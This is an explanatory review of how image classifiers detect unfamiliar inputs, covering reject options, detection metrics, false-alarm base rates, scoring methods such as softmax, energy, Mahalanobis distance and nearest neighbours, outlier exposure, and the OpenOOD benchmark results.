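# How machine-learning systems cope with unforeseen situations and few labels: methods and their limits in safety-relevant use

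## What an open world is, and how detection of the unfamiliar is measured

Engineers fit a machine-learning model to a fixed set of examples, the training data, and then use it on inputs collected later. A classifier in a car, for instance, gives each camera image one label from a list fixed in training, such as car, cyclist and pedestrian, and cannot give any other. When something not on the list appears on the road, safety depends on whether the system detects that it is unfamiliar, how the system responds, and whether it can learn the new category from the few labelled examples available.

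### The closed-world assumption and how it breaks

Most standard methods rely on a closed-world assumption. In their review *Open-world Machine Learning*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe this as assuming that the environment does not change and that the model can stay the same after deployment. For a classifier, this means that the classes it encounters in use are exactly those in its training data. An open world is a setting where this assumption fails because the system will encounter classes, conditions or events that were not in its training data.

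The way a classifier calculates probabilities makes the failure hard to spot in its output. The model computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 100%. If a deer steps in front of the camera, the model has to divide the whole 100% among car, cyclist and pedestrian. Zhu and colleagues note that models tend to do this with high confidence, so the output for the deer can look like the output for an ordinary cyclist.

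Statisticians treat the training examples as draws from a probability distribution. An input from the same distribution is called in-distribution, or familiar, and any other input is called out-of-distribution (OOD), or unfamiliar. Inputs can be unfamiliar in different ways, and the right response depends on the way in which they are unfamiliar.

Snow is a common example of covariate shift. A camera system trained in summer will record white roads and blurred outlines in winter, but its list of labels still includes the right one for a pedestrian. The deer is an example of semantic shift because it belongs to a class the system never learned, so every label the system could give is wrong. Researchers on games and robots use "novelty" to mean a change in the objects, rules or behaviour of an environment that breaks an assumption of the system acting in it. For example, if a town reverses a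 one-way street overnight, a route planned the day before leads into oncoming traffic. The cars and kerbs look the same as before, so a detector that inspects one image at a time may find nothing unusual.

Real events mix these types. Snow deep enough to hide the lane markings changes the pictures, and it also changes how other drivers behave.

### From noticing to learning

An open-world system must notice the unfamiliar, respond safely, obtain labels, learn from them, and keep what it already knew. In Zhu and colleagues' deer example, the classifier's confidence falls below a set level, which triggers an alarm, and the car slows or stops. Later, software groups the stored pictures of unexplained objects and gives the deer a class of its own. The model then learns that class from one or a few pictures without losing its earlier skills.

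The response, or fallback, should be a separate step in the sequence because it has to come before any learning. *AI Autonomy* (2022) emphasizes a response that lets the task continue, which is harder to achieve than stopping. Makers can also reduce the need for fallbacks by confining the system to an operational design domain, a written list of the conditions it has to handle.

Scarce labels cause the most problems in the last three steps. People have to provide the labels. Software can sort unexplained inputs into clusters without help, but according to *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021), the clusters will probably be more accurate and have meaningful names if the system can ask a person. People are slow, and in medicine only specialists, who have other work to do, can label the images.

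Learning a class from a handful of labelled pictures is hard because the pictures may have more than one thing in common. Three photographs of deer, all taken at dusk beside pine trees, fit "deer" and "dusk beside pine trees" equally well. Few-shot learning, which means learning a class or task from a handful of examples, usually addresses this by starting from a pre-trained model, which has already learned general visual features from a large dataset. Testing the model also requires labels. If it gets 18 of 20 held-back images right, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 68% to 99%, which is too wide to certify the model.

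Keeping old knowledge is difficult because the new class and the old ones share internal parameters. Adjusting those parameters to recognize deer can make the model worse at recognizing cyclists, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Retraining on all the old and new data can remedy this, but it takes a lot of computation, and a few new examples among millions of old ones have little effect on the result.

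### The option to reject

The idea that a classifier may decline to answer goes back to C. K. Chow's work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) presented the best rule for trading errors against rejections. As described in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers* (Dalitz, 2009), the machine rejects a character when the most likely class has a probability below 1 − t. A lower t means fewer errors and more rejections. A character exactly at this threshold has a probability t of being misread, so rejecting it avoids t errors on average and adds one rejection. The best t is therefore the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. If calling a clerk costs a tenth as much as misreading a cheque, t is 0.1, and the machine should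 answer only when its top probability is at least 90%.

Chow assumed a complete list of classes with known probabilities, so the only reason to reject an input was ambiguity, as with a smudged character that might be a 3 or an 8. A Greek letter in English text poses a different problem. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) separate ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection, where the input is too unlike anything in the training data. Adding an "unknown" class to the list does not solve this problem because, as Dalitz points out, nobody can estimate the distribution of that class from training data that contain no examples of it. Novelty rejection needs another measure of how unfamiliar an input is, such as its distance from the nearest training examples. Hendrickx and colleagues describe designs in which a separate component computes that measure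 and filters inputs before the predictor receives them. Such a component can be added to any existing model, but it cannot make use of the predictor's mistakes.

### Scores, thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

Any such detector reduces an input x to one number, the score s(x), and compares it with a threshold γ chosen by an engineer. If s(x) is greater than γ, the detector flags x as unfamiliar; otherwise it accepts x. Some papers use the opposite convention, in which a high score means familiar. A simple score is the negative of the classifier's highest class probability, so lower confidence gives a higher score. Lowering γ catches more unfamiliar inputs but also flags more familiar ones by mistake.

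AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector without fixing γ. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores as stranger than a random familiar one. Suppose three familiar frames score 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar frames score 3 and 5. The unfamiliar frame scores higher in five of the six pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar frame, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. A detector that guesses at random gets 50% on average.

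FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, measures a detector's errors at a single threshold. The evaluator sets the threshold γ so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then calculates the share of unfamiliar inputs that it also accepts. Lower is better. *In or Out?* (2023) and *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) both use this definition. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) reverses the roles. Its threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs, and its FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged as unfamiliar. One detector can have very different values under the two conventions, so a reader has to check which one a paper uses before comparing figures.

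A deployed detector runs at one threshold, but AUROC averages its performance over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) gives the example of antivirus software, for which experts consider a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000 or lower tolerable. A detector's performance at a false-alarm rate of one in three still contributes to its AUROC, even though it doesn't matter to any user.

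This distorts some comparisons more than others. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, found that the same detector scored best on both AUROC and a threshold measure for eight of nine kinds of artificial disturbance. AUROC was therefore a decent guide to which detector to choose, but a worse guide to whether that detector would work in use, because a detector could separate normal from disturbed behaviour well and still be slow to cross its alarm threshold.

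### When better detection makes worse answers

A system can aim to flag unfamiliar input or to give the right answer on it, which is called OOD generalisation. For the deer, only flagging is possible. For the pedestrian in snow, the right answer is plainly better, since a car that flagged every snowy frame would be useless in snow. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reconciles the two goals by defining detection as the search for inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize", so someone must decide which inputs those are. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) also asks developers to make this choice deliberately, and suggests that for many uses, a model that copes with mild covariate shift would be better than one that only reports it.

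The choice matters because training for one goal can damage the other. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, measured the damage on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary classifier labelled 96.11% of clean test images correctly, and 87.35% of the same images with random noise added. It was poor at detecting images from other classes, with an FPR95 of 41.96%. Fine-tuning it on photographs of other things, with a penalty for confident predictions on them, reduced FPR95 to 6.63% but also reduced accuracy on noisy images to 72.57%.

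Accuracy on clean images hardly changed (96.04%), so a check on clean images alone would not have revealed the damage. Hendrycks and colleagues, who had introduced this kind of training, set the strength of the penalty so that it barely affected ordinary accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues trace the effect to overlap between the two kinds of unfamiliar input. Their inequality puts a floor under the error on altered images of familiar classes:

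error ≥ C − √2 · √(L − log K) − 2d

K is the number of classes, and L is the average penalty on images of unknown classes. L is lowest, at log K, when the model spreads its probability evenly. C is a constant for the given model family and data, and d measures how far apart the altered images and the unknown classes are for that family of models. Successful detection training pushes L towards log K, which makes the middle term vanish and raises the lower bound. A large d lowers the bound. Since nobody knows C or d in advance, the inequality is more useful for explaining the direction of the effect than for predicting its size.

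The size of these effects varied. In a separate run, a very light penalty (weight 0.0005) cut FPR95 from 35.15% to 8.36% but raised the error on noisy images from 9.55% to 13.58%. A penalty a thousand times heavier lowered FPR95 by less than three further points and added about five points of error. On ImageNet-200, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the same kind of training barely reduced accuracy under noise (from 74.84% to 74.75%), but it also improved FPR95 only slightly, from 58.23% to 53.62%.

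The conflict also seems avoidable. Zhang and colleagues' own method trains the model to detect unfamiliar inputs without making it less certain when choosing among the classes. On CIFAR-10 it reached an FPR95 of 5.89% with 88.01% accuracy on noisy images. The method still needs outlier photographs, and these accuracy figures come from one kind of artificial noise, which is quite different from real conditions such as snow. Even so, the results suggest that the common training method causes the conflict.

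### Why most alarms are false

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, so both are convenient for comparing detectors, but neither can measure what share of alarms will be real. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel cautioned that AUROC is not ideal when one kind of input greatly outnumbers the other.

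A detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar frames and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones has an FPR95 of 5% under either convention, which is better than the 6.63% above. Even this detector would raise mostly false alarms if one frame in 10,000 were unfamiliar. Among 10,000 frames, the single unfamiliar one would yield 0.95 true alarms on average, and the 9,999 familiar ones would yield about 500 false alarms. The share of real alarms would be 0.95 / (0.95 + 500), or about 0.2%.

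Only the rarity of the unfamiliar produces this result, as the same detector shows at other rates:

| Unfamiliar frames | True alarms per 10,000 frames | False alarms per 10,000 frames | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1 in 6 | 1,583 | 417 | 79% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.95 | 500 | 0.2% |

Benchmarks fall near the top of this table, where unfamiliar inputs are common. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, tested with one unfamiliar input for every five familiar ones, which is the second row. Unfamiliar inputs are much rarer on roads and in hospital wards, so those settings fall much nearer the bottom.

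Catching more of the unfamiliar frames barely raises the share of alarms that are real. Even if the detector caught every unfamiliar frame, that share would still be 0.2%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one familiar frame in 10,500. That rate is close to what the antivirus engineers tolerate and about 500 times lower than the 5% in the example.

At ten frames a second, 10,000 frames take less than 17 minutes, so a car with this detector would get a false alarm every two seconds on average. If it braked at each one, it could not drive and would endanger the cars behind it. In practice, false alarms come in runs, because a strange shadow stays in view for many frames. A designer can require several flags in a row before the car reacts, which reduces interruptions but does little against a shadow that persists. Published figures can be far worse. *Benchmark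 AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested detectors of unusual events in surveillance video, set to catch 90% of anomalous frames. They produced a median of about 31,931 false alarms an hour, at a frame rate of 36,000 frames an hour.

On a hospital ward, the limit is human attention. Suppose a monitor checks 30 patients every five minutes. It would take about 28 hours to make 10,000 readings, and in that time it would call staff to a bedside for nothing about every three minutes, with only one real case. Staff would soon stop coming. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a 2000 paper on alarms against computer intruders, Axelsson judged that most operators lose all faith in a device when half of its alarms are false. His evidence came from control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills, so it applies to nurses only by analogy, but in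 the ward example 99.8% of the alarms are false.

Such a detector raises about 526 false alarms for each true one. Weighing the harms as Chow does, reacting to every alarm is worthwhile only if missing an unfamiliar frame does more than 526 times the harm of a needless reaction. The detector might well justify easing off the accelerator for a moment, but probably not an emergency stop on a motorway.

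## Image classifiers shown classes they were not trained on

In the standard laboratory test of a detector, researchers train a classifier on one set of classes, such as the ten in CIFAR-10, which include airplanes, cats and trucks. They then show it new images from those classes mixed with images of something else, such as house numbers, and score how unfamiliar each image is. A good detector gives the house numbers higher scores than the images from the ten classes. Because researchers know the true class of every image, they can measure how often the detector is right.

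### Open-set recognition

Scheirer and colleagues set out this problem in 2013 under the name open-set recognition. An ordinary classifier divides the whole space of possible inputs among its classes, so even a region far from every training example belongs to some class. They called such regions open space and proposed penalising a classifier for claiming them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, adapt their measure, the open-space risk, to detectors in general:

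R = U / (U + F)

The risk is U / (U + F), where U is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts as familiar and F is the share of familiar inputs that it accepts. A detector that accepts everything has a risk of 50%, and one that accepts 95% of familiar inputs and 5% of unfamiliar ones has a risk of 5%. A detector could bring the risk to zero by accepting only a few very typical images, so designers have to balance it against performance on the known classes.

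Open-set methods usually reduce the probability of each class towards zero as an input moves away from the training data (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*). OpenMax (Bendale and Boult, 2016) applies this idea to deep networks. It compares an input's logits with the average logits of each known class, lowers the logits of classes whose averages are far from the input's, and adds the amount removed to an extra "unknown" class. This extra class needs no training examples, so OpenMax avoids Dalitz's objection that nobody has training examples of the unknown.

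### Scores from the classifier's output

A network turns an image into features, the features into logits, and the logits into probabilities. A detector can take its score from any of these stages without changing the classifier. The simplest score uses the probabilities, which the softmax function computes from the logits:

s(x) = −max p_c(x), where p_c(x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

Here f_c(x) is the logit for class c, and the maximum is over all classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this score in 2016 as a baseline for later methods to beat. They did not think the top probability was a good measure of confidence. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%. If one logit is modestly larger than the others, the exponential in the formula makes its probability much larger, so networks rarely spread probability evenly across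 classes, even for meaningless inputs.

The score works because images from known classes usually get even higher probabilities. The digit classifier had an AUROC of 90% against the noise, but this dropped to 85% against typeface characters, which look more like handwritten digits. A CIFAR-10 classifier reached 95% against photographs of scenes, although it gave those scenes an average top probability of 72%.

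Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose a three-class model gives one image the logits (10, 2, 1) and another (3, −5, −6). The second image's logits are each 7 lower, so the differences are the same and both images get a top probability of 99.95%. Softmax discards the overall size of the logits, which might have distinguished the two images.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep that information by using the energy of an image as its score:

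E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

The energies of the two images are about −10 and −3, exactly 7 apart, and the detector ranks the second image as stranger because its energy is higher. Liu and colleagues also show why the top softmax probability is a flawed score. Its logarithm equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar images tend to have lower energies and higher top logits, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images.

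In one example, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a top probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to a house number, while their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six unfamiliar datasets, switching from softmax to energy scores cut the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%, and it fell on textures and house numbers. Most of the improvement was therefore at the strict threshold used for FPR95.

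Liu and colleagues justify the energy score by arguing that training lowers the energy of familiar images when it raises the logit of the right class. But the training loss, like softmax, depends only on differences between logits. A network could add the same amount to all its logits for an image, changing the energy but not the loss. Training often produces low energy on familiar images, but the loss does not guarantee it.

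### Scores from the features

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take their score from the features instead. They average the features of the training images in each class c to get a centre, μ_c. They also estimate a single covariance matrix, Σ, which records how widely the features spread around these centres in each direction. If z is the feature vector of a new image, its score is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest centre:

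s(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to displacements in directions where familiar images vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image 2 units from the centre along the first feature gets a score of (2/2)² = 1, while an image 2 units away along the second gets (2/0.5)² = 16.

This score suits features that form a Gaussian cloud of the same shape around each class's centre. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that such clouds would produce class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. Other distributions can also produce softmax probabilities, so the argument makes Gaussian features plausible but does not prove that a trained network has them.

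In early tests, with the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the softmax score flagged 32% of house-number images as unfamiliar and the plain Mahalanobis score flagged 55%. Lee and colleagues raised the Mahalanobis figure to 96% by slightly adjusting each test image and combining the distances from several layers of the network. The method is also convenient when labels are scarce, because an engineer can add a class without retraining the network, by computing the class's centre from the labelled examples and updating the covariance matrix Σ.

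Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the Gaussian assumption, and the features of each class failed a standard test of normality. Their own score makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds. It rescales every feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance from the new image to its k-th nearest training image:

s(x) = ‖z* − z₍k₎‖

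Here z* is the rescaled vector of the new image and z₍k₎ is that of the k-th nearest training image. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10. With the 50th neighbour instead of the first, one odd training image cannot make every new image near it look familiar.

On the same CIFAR-10 classifier, nearest neighbours had an average FPR95 of 29.15%, against 37.94% for Mahalanobis distance, but the better method depended on the dataset. Mahalanobis distance accepted 9% of house numbers, against 28% for nearest neighbours, but 84% of photographs of places, against 48%. An engineer who tested only on house numbers would therefore have chosen the worse method for places.

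The nearest-neighbour score needs features in which each class forms a tight group. Sun and colleagues found that plain distances between an ordinary classifier's features performed poorly, so they rescale the vectors. They also trained a classifier with a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of same-class images together, and the average FPR95 fell to 11.07%. FPR95 was still 38.83% when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs with 100 other classes. The detector also has to store features for the whole training set. Zhang, Yang and colleagues warn that this takes memory and leaves the features open to privacy attacks.

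### Training on outliers

All of these scores can work with a classifier whose makers gave no thought to unfamiliar images. Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues behind the CIFAR-10 trade-off in the previous section, changes the training. Engineers collect images outside the known classes and add a second term to the loss:

loss = average of [−log p_y(x)] + α · average of [−(1/K) Σ_c log p_c(x′)]

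The first average is over training images x with their correct labels y, and the second is over outliers x′. K is the number of known classes, and α is a weight. The second term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. With three classes, an even prediction gives this term a loss of log 3, or about 1.10, while a prediction of 98%, 1% and 1% gives about 3.08. The network therefore learns to spread its predictions more evenly on outliers, which allows them to be detected with the ordinary softmax score.

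Liu and colleagues propose a variant that penalises familiar images with energies above one limit and outliers with energies below another, without constraining the outliers' probabilities. This directly enforces an energy gap between the two groups, which ordinary training does not guarantee. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure reached an average FPR95 of 8.53% and the energy variant 3.32%, both far better than any score applied to a classifier not trained with outliers in the same tests.

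These results depend on the choice of outliers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues made sure that the outliers and the test images shared no classes, a precaution missing from the earlier version of their benchmark. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, outlier exposure had an AUROC of 88.3% on near-OOD images, against 80.3% for the softmax score alone. One of the near-OOD datasets was very similar to the outliers. On far-OOD images, which looked quite different from the outliers, outlier exposure had an AUROC of 81.4%, slightly below the 82.4% for nearest neighbours, which used no outliers.

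Giving outliers a separate class has the same problem. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Yucen Lily Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an added class, "other". The network recognised bottles and cans as "other", presumably because they are like cups. It did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

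### Ensembles and epistemic uncertainty

Another approach is to check whether several models agree. A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same data, usually from different random starting points. This training should make the networks agree on familiar images, but it does not ensure that they agree on unfamiliar ones.

Disagreement helps to separate two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, as with a smudged character that could be a 3 or an 8. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to determine which model is right. Entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability, gives the relation between them:

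entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

The average entropy is the aleatoric part, and the disagreement is the epistemic part. Suppose two networks classify the smudged character, and each gives 50% to "3" and 50% to "8". The average prediction and each network's own prediction have the same entropy, log 2 or about 0.69, so the disagreement is zero. If one network gives 100% to "3" and the other gives 100% to "8", the average prediction is still 50–50, but each network's own entropy is zero, so the whole 0.69 is disagreement. A softmax score on the average prediction would be the same in both cases.

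Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty measures doubt about the model, which shrinks as data from the known classes accumulate. Unlimited data from those classes would remove all doubt about the model's parameters, but there would still be as many unknown classes as before. They illustrated this with a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks that represented uncertainty about the final layer only. As they added training data, its detection of unknown classes got worse and approached that of a single ordinary model.

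The objection is strongest for a simple model like this one, where enough data can determine every parameter. In a large network, many parameter settings can fit the familiar images equally well but disagree on others, so an ensemble might keep some of its value even with a lot of data. An experiment on one layer cannot show how much. An ensemble can also miss an unfamiliar image if all its members misclassify it in the same way.

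### The OpenOOD comparison

By 2023, researchers had published well over a hundred papers on the problem, but they had tested their methods on such different data that few results were comparable. Zhang, Yang and colleagues built OpenOOD v1.5 to fix this. It covers about 40 methods and four sets of familiar classes: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200, and ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training photographs. They removed more than 2,500 images from the datasets of unfamiliar classes because they overlapped with the CIFAR classes.

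For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images show other objects, such as bottles and apples, while the far-OOD images show digits, textures and scenes. The classes in ImageNet-1K are too varied to separate near from far by subject, so Zhang, Yang and colleagues used difficulty instead, labelling as near the datasets on which detectors did worst. Detectors therefore score lower on near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K partly because of how the category was defined.

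The table gives the AUROC of the main methods in per cent. One of them, ASH, alters the network's internal activations before computing a score. It did best of the methods that work on an already trained ImageNet-1K classifier.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| OpenMax | 87.6 | 89.6 | 74.8 | 89.3 |
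| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | not tested | not tested |

ASH leads on ImageNet-1K but scores about 13 points below the softmax baseline on near-OOD images in CIFAR-10. Nearest neighbours beats the baseline on CIFAR-10 but falls five points below it on near-OOD images in ImageNet-1K, although it still does well on far-OOD ones. Zhang, Yang and colleagues conclude that there is "no single winner", and they blame this partly on inconsistent tests in earlier research. A method's designers could tune it to one kind of data without discovering that it failed on another.

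How well a detector works also depends on the type of network. ASH did much worse on transformers, a newer design, than on the convolutional networks it was developed for, while a variant of Mahalanobis distance did much better on transformers. A ranking of detectors is therefore reliable only for the combination of network and data on which it was measured.

The results for Mahalanobis distance dropped the most. Its AUROC on near-OOD images in the ImageNet-1K benchmark was 55.4%, which is close to guessing. The version that combines several layers had caught 96% of house numbers in the original paper, but its AUROC on far-OOD images in the CIFAR-10 benchmark was 73.9%. Zhang, Yang and colleagues note that Lee and colleagues, among others, had tuned their settings on test images, including unfamiliar ones. In OpenOOD, the images for tuning came from different classes. However, Lee and colleagues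 reported that tuning on familiar data alone preserved their method's performance, so test-set tuning may not explain the whole drop.

On near-OOD images in the ImageNet-1K tests, the more elaborate scores developed over seven years had improved little on the baseline, with ASH gaining about two points. Changing the classifier's training images helped more. AugMix, which trains the classifier on randomly distorted mixtures of each picture, raised ASH's result to 82.2%, the best in the comparison, and made the classifier slightly more accurate. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggest that varied training images make a network rely less on incidental patterns that unfamiliar images might share.

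### The full-spectrum test

In the standard test, all the familiar images resemble the training data, and every unfamiliar image belongs to an unknown class. A real camera also records known classes in unusual conditions, and a detector should accept a blurred dog as a dog while still rejecting an unknown animal. The full-spectrum version of OpenOOD therefore adds familiar classes whose images differ from the training data, a change called covariate shift. These additions include blurred or noisy photographs, pictures of the same objects in other styles, and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs.

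Most detectors did much worse on this test. On ImageNet-1K, the softmax score's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD images. Most other methods fell by more than ten points on near-OOD images. MOS, which first sorts classes into broad groups, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. Zhang, Yang and colleagues regard the extra alarms as errors because a person would still recognise the blurred dog.

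Penalising detectors for raising alarms on shifted images of known classes may be too strict for a safety system. The classifier's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 54.4% when the test included these images, so it was mislabelling many of the pictures the detectors were supposed to accept. An alarm on a blurred dog that the classifier would have called a sofa is useful, even though this test counts it against the detector. The test measures how well a detector isolates new classes. An evaluator would have to compare the alarms with the classifier's mistakes to find out whether they prevent wrong answers.

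The right response also depends on the kind of shift. Engineers might clean up a noisy image, discard a corrupted one, or collect labels for a new class. Jaziri and colleagues tested whether existing scores could guide this choice. They gave detectors for CIFAR-10 several kinds of unfamiliar input, including flipped images, butterflies and handwritten digits. The detectors separated most of these from the familiar images, but the scores for the different kinds overlapped heavily. Using the scores to identify the kind of input was far less accurate than using them to detect that it was unfamiliar.

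The paper that introduces DISC, a method for detecting unfamiliar images, proves that under mild conditions two different distributions of such images can produce exactly the same distribution of a single-number score, so no test on that score can tell them apart. DISC instead takes many measurements while an image generator removes different amounts of noise from the picture. The paper reports that DISC detects unfamiliar images at least as well as leading methods and can also identify the kind of shift. However, the logic of the proof applies to any summary that discards information, including a list of several numbers. DISC's practical advantage therefore depends on whether its measurements differ for the shifts that matter to the user.

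### Whether a classifier contains the needed information

More fundamentally, Li and colleagues argue that a classifier learns only what it needs to separate its known classes, which may not include the features that distinguish an unknown class from them. Feature-based scores measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images, while logit-based scores measure how uncertain the classifier is about which known label to choose. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution, so a detector can get this wrong even when its score is accurate.

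Their simplest demonstration uses a network trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, which labelled 95% of images from those classes correctly. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The network needed features such as fur and legs to tell cats from airplanes and trucks, but dogs have these too, and its training never required a feature that separates cats from dogs.

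A network with three classes is an extreme case, since one with 1,000 classes has to learn far more distinctions. Li and colleagues therefore ran what they call an oracle test on four networks trained on ImageNet-1K. They trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar images from those of unfamiliar ones, and supplied the correct answers, which a real detector never gets. On the harder datasets, the oracle still could not separate the two groups cleanly, which suggests that the features lacked some of the necessary information.

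They call the oracle's remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method. That is a little too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier, which can only draw a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate some of the images it confused. But the oracle had the large advantage of being given the unfamiliar images beforehand, so its failures are good evidence of a real limit.

The same experiments showed that most feature directions were irrelevant to any one detection task and added noise to the distance, a problem that better detectors could in principle reduce. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose the most useful directions, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so this approach could help only engineers who know roughly what kind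 of unfamiliar object to expect.

Logit-based scores fail in two opposite ways. Some familiar images are ambiguous, such as a photograph of objects from two known classes. The classifier's confidence in these images is appropriately low, so the detector flags them as unfamiliar. When Li and colleagues compared only such images with unknown classes, the AUROC was about 0.6. Some unfamiliar images, on the other hand, produce confident predictions. Pictures of striped textures got scores almost indistinguishable from those of familiar images, and every logit-based method the researchers tested on these pictures performed close to chance.

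Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar datasets, the softmax score missed an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar images when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 5% of familiar ones. This miss rate is called FPR95, and it also averaged over 60% for energy and the other logit-based scores. Open-space risk is the share of accepted images that are unfamiliar, given equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images. For the softmax score it was 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.95), or 41%, not much better than the 50% of a detector that accepts everything.

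Summing the softmax and Mahalanobis scores helped some networks on the textures dataset but gave no clear advantage on the others. Outlier exposure improved detection of most unknown classes but reduced accuracy on known classes under covariate shift by more than 10%. The shifted images came from other photograph collections and from 15 kinds of artificial corruption, including snow, frost and fog. This result confirms, under a wider range of conditions, the loss that Zhang, Feng and colleagues had measured with noise.

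Larger models reduced the error slowly. The largest network tested, a version of DINOv2, learned its features from a large collection of unlabeled images. Even with those features, the oracle had an error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a dataset of classes outside ImageNet-1K. Error here is 100% minus the AUROC, so the oracle ranked more than one in 20 pairs of images in the wrong order. The best practical detector did worse than the oracle at every model size.

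Li and colleagues call for methods that aim to estimate the probability that an input came from a different distribution than the training data. They do not recommend density models, which estimate how probable an image is, as the solution, because those have failures of their own.

### What the scores can still do

A detector can be useful even if its score doesn't directly measure what we want to know, provided the two are usually correlated. Hendrycks and Gimpel claimed only this for the softmax score. The correlation is strongest on far-OOD images, where the AUROC on ImageNet-1K was 85.2% for softmax and 95.7% for ASH. A score that takes little compute and catches many grossly unsuitable inputs is worth having, especially if responding to an alarm takes little effort.

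An average over a dataset can hide a complete failure on one kind of image. OpenOOD classes textures as far-OOD (far out-of-distribution), and these include the striped images on which Li and colleagues' logit-based scores did little better than guessing. To a person, stripes look nothing like the objects in ImageNet-1K. How strange an image looks is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a detector will catch it, so engineers have to test detectors on the particular hazards that concern them.

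The best evidence for improvement is for broad pre-training. Zhang, Yang and colleagues attached a simple classifier to the features of a smaller DINOv2 network and compared it with a network of the same design trained only on ImageNet-1K. DINOv2 was better at detecting near-OOD and far-OOD images in both the standard and full-spectrum tests, and it classified known classes more accurately. CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, improved far-OOD detection but gave mixed results on near-OOD images.

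Li and colleagues agree that extensive pre-training over many classes generally helps. A network that has learned from many kinds of animal has features that distinguish dogs from cats, even if its final labels cover only cats. In their comparison of 54 networks, detection mostly improved along with accuracy on ImageNet-1K. Among the most accurate networks, the pre-training data made more of a difference.

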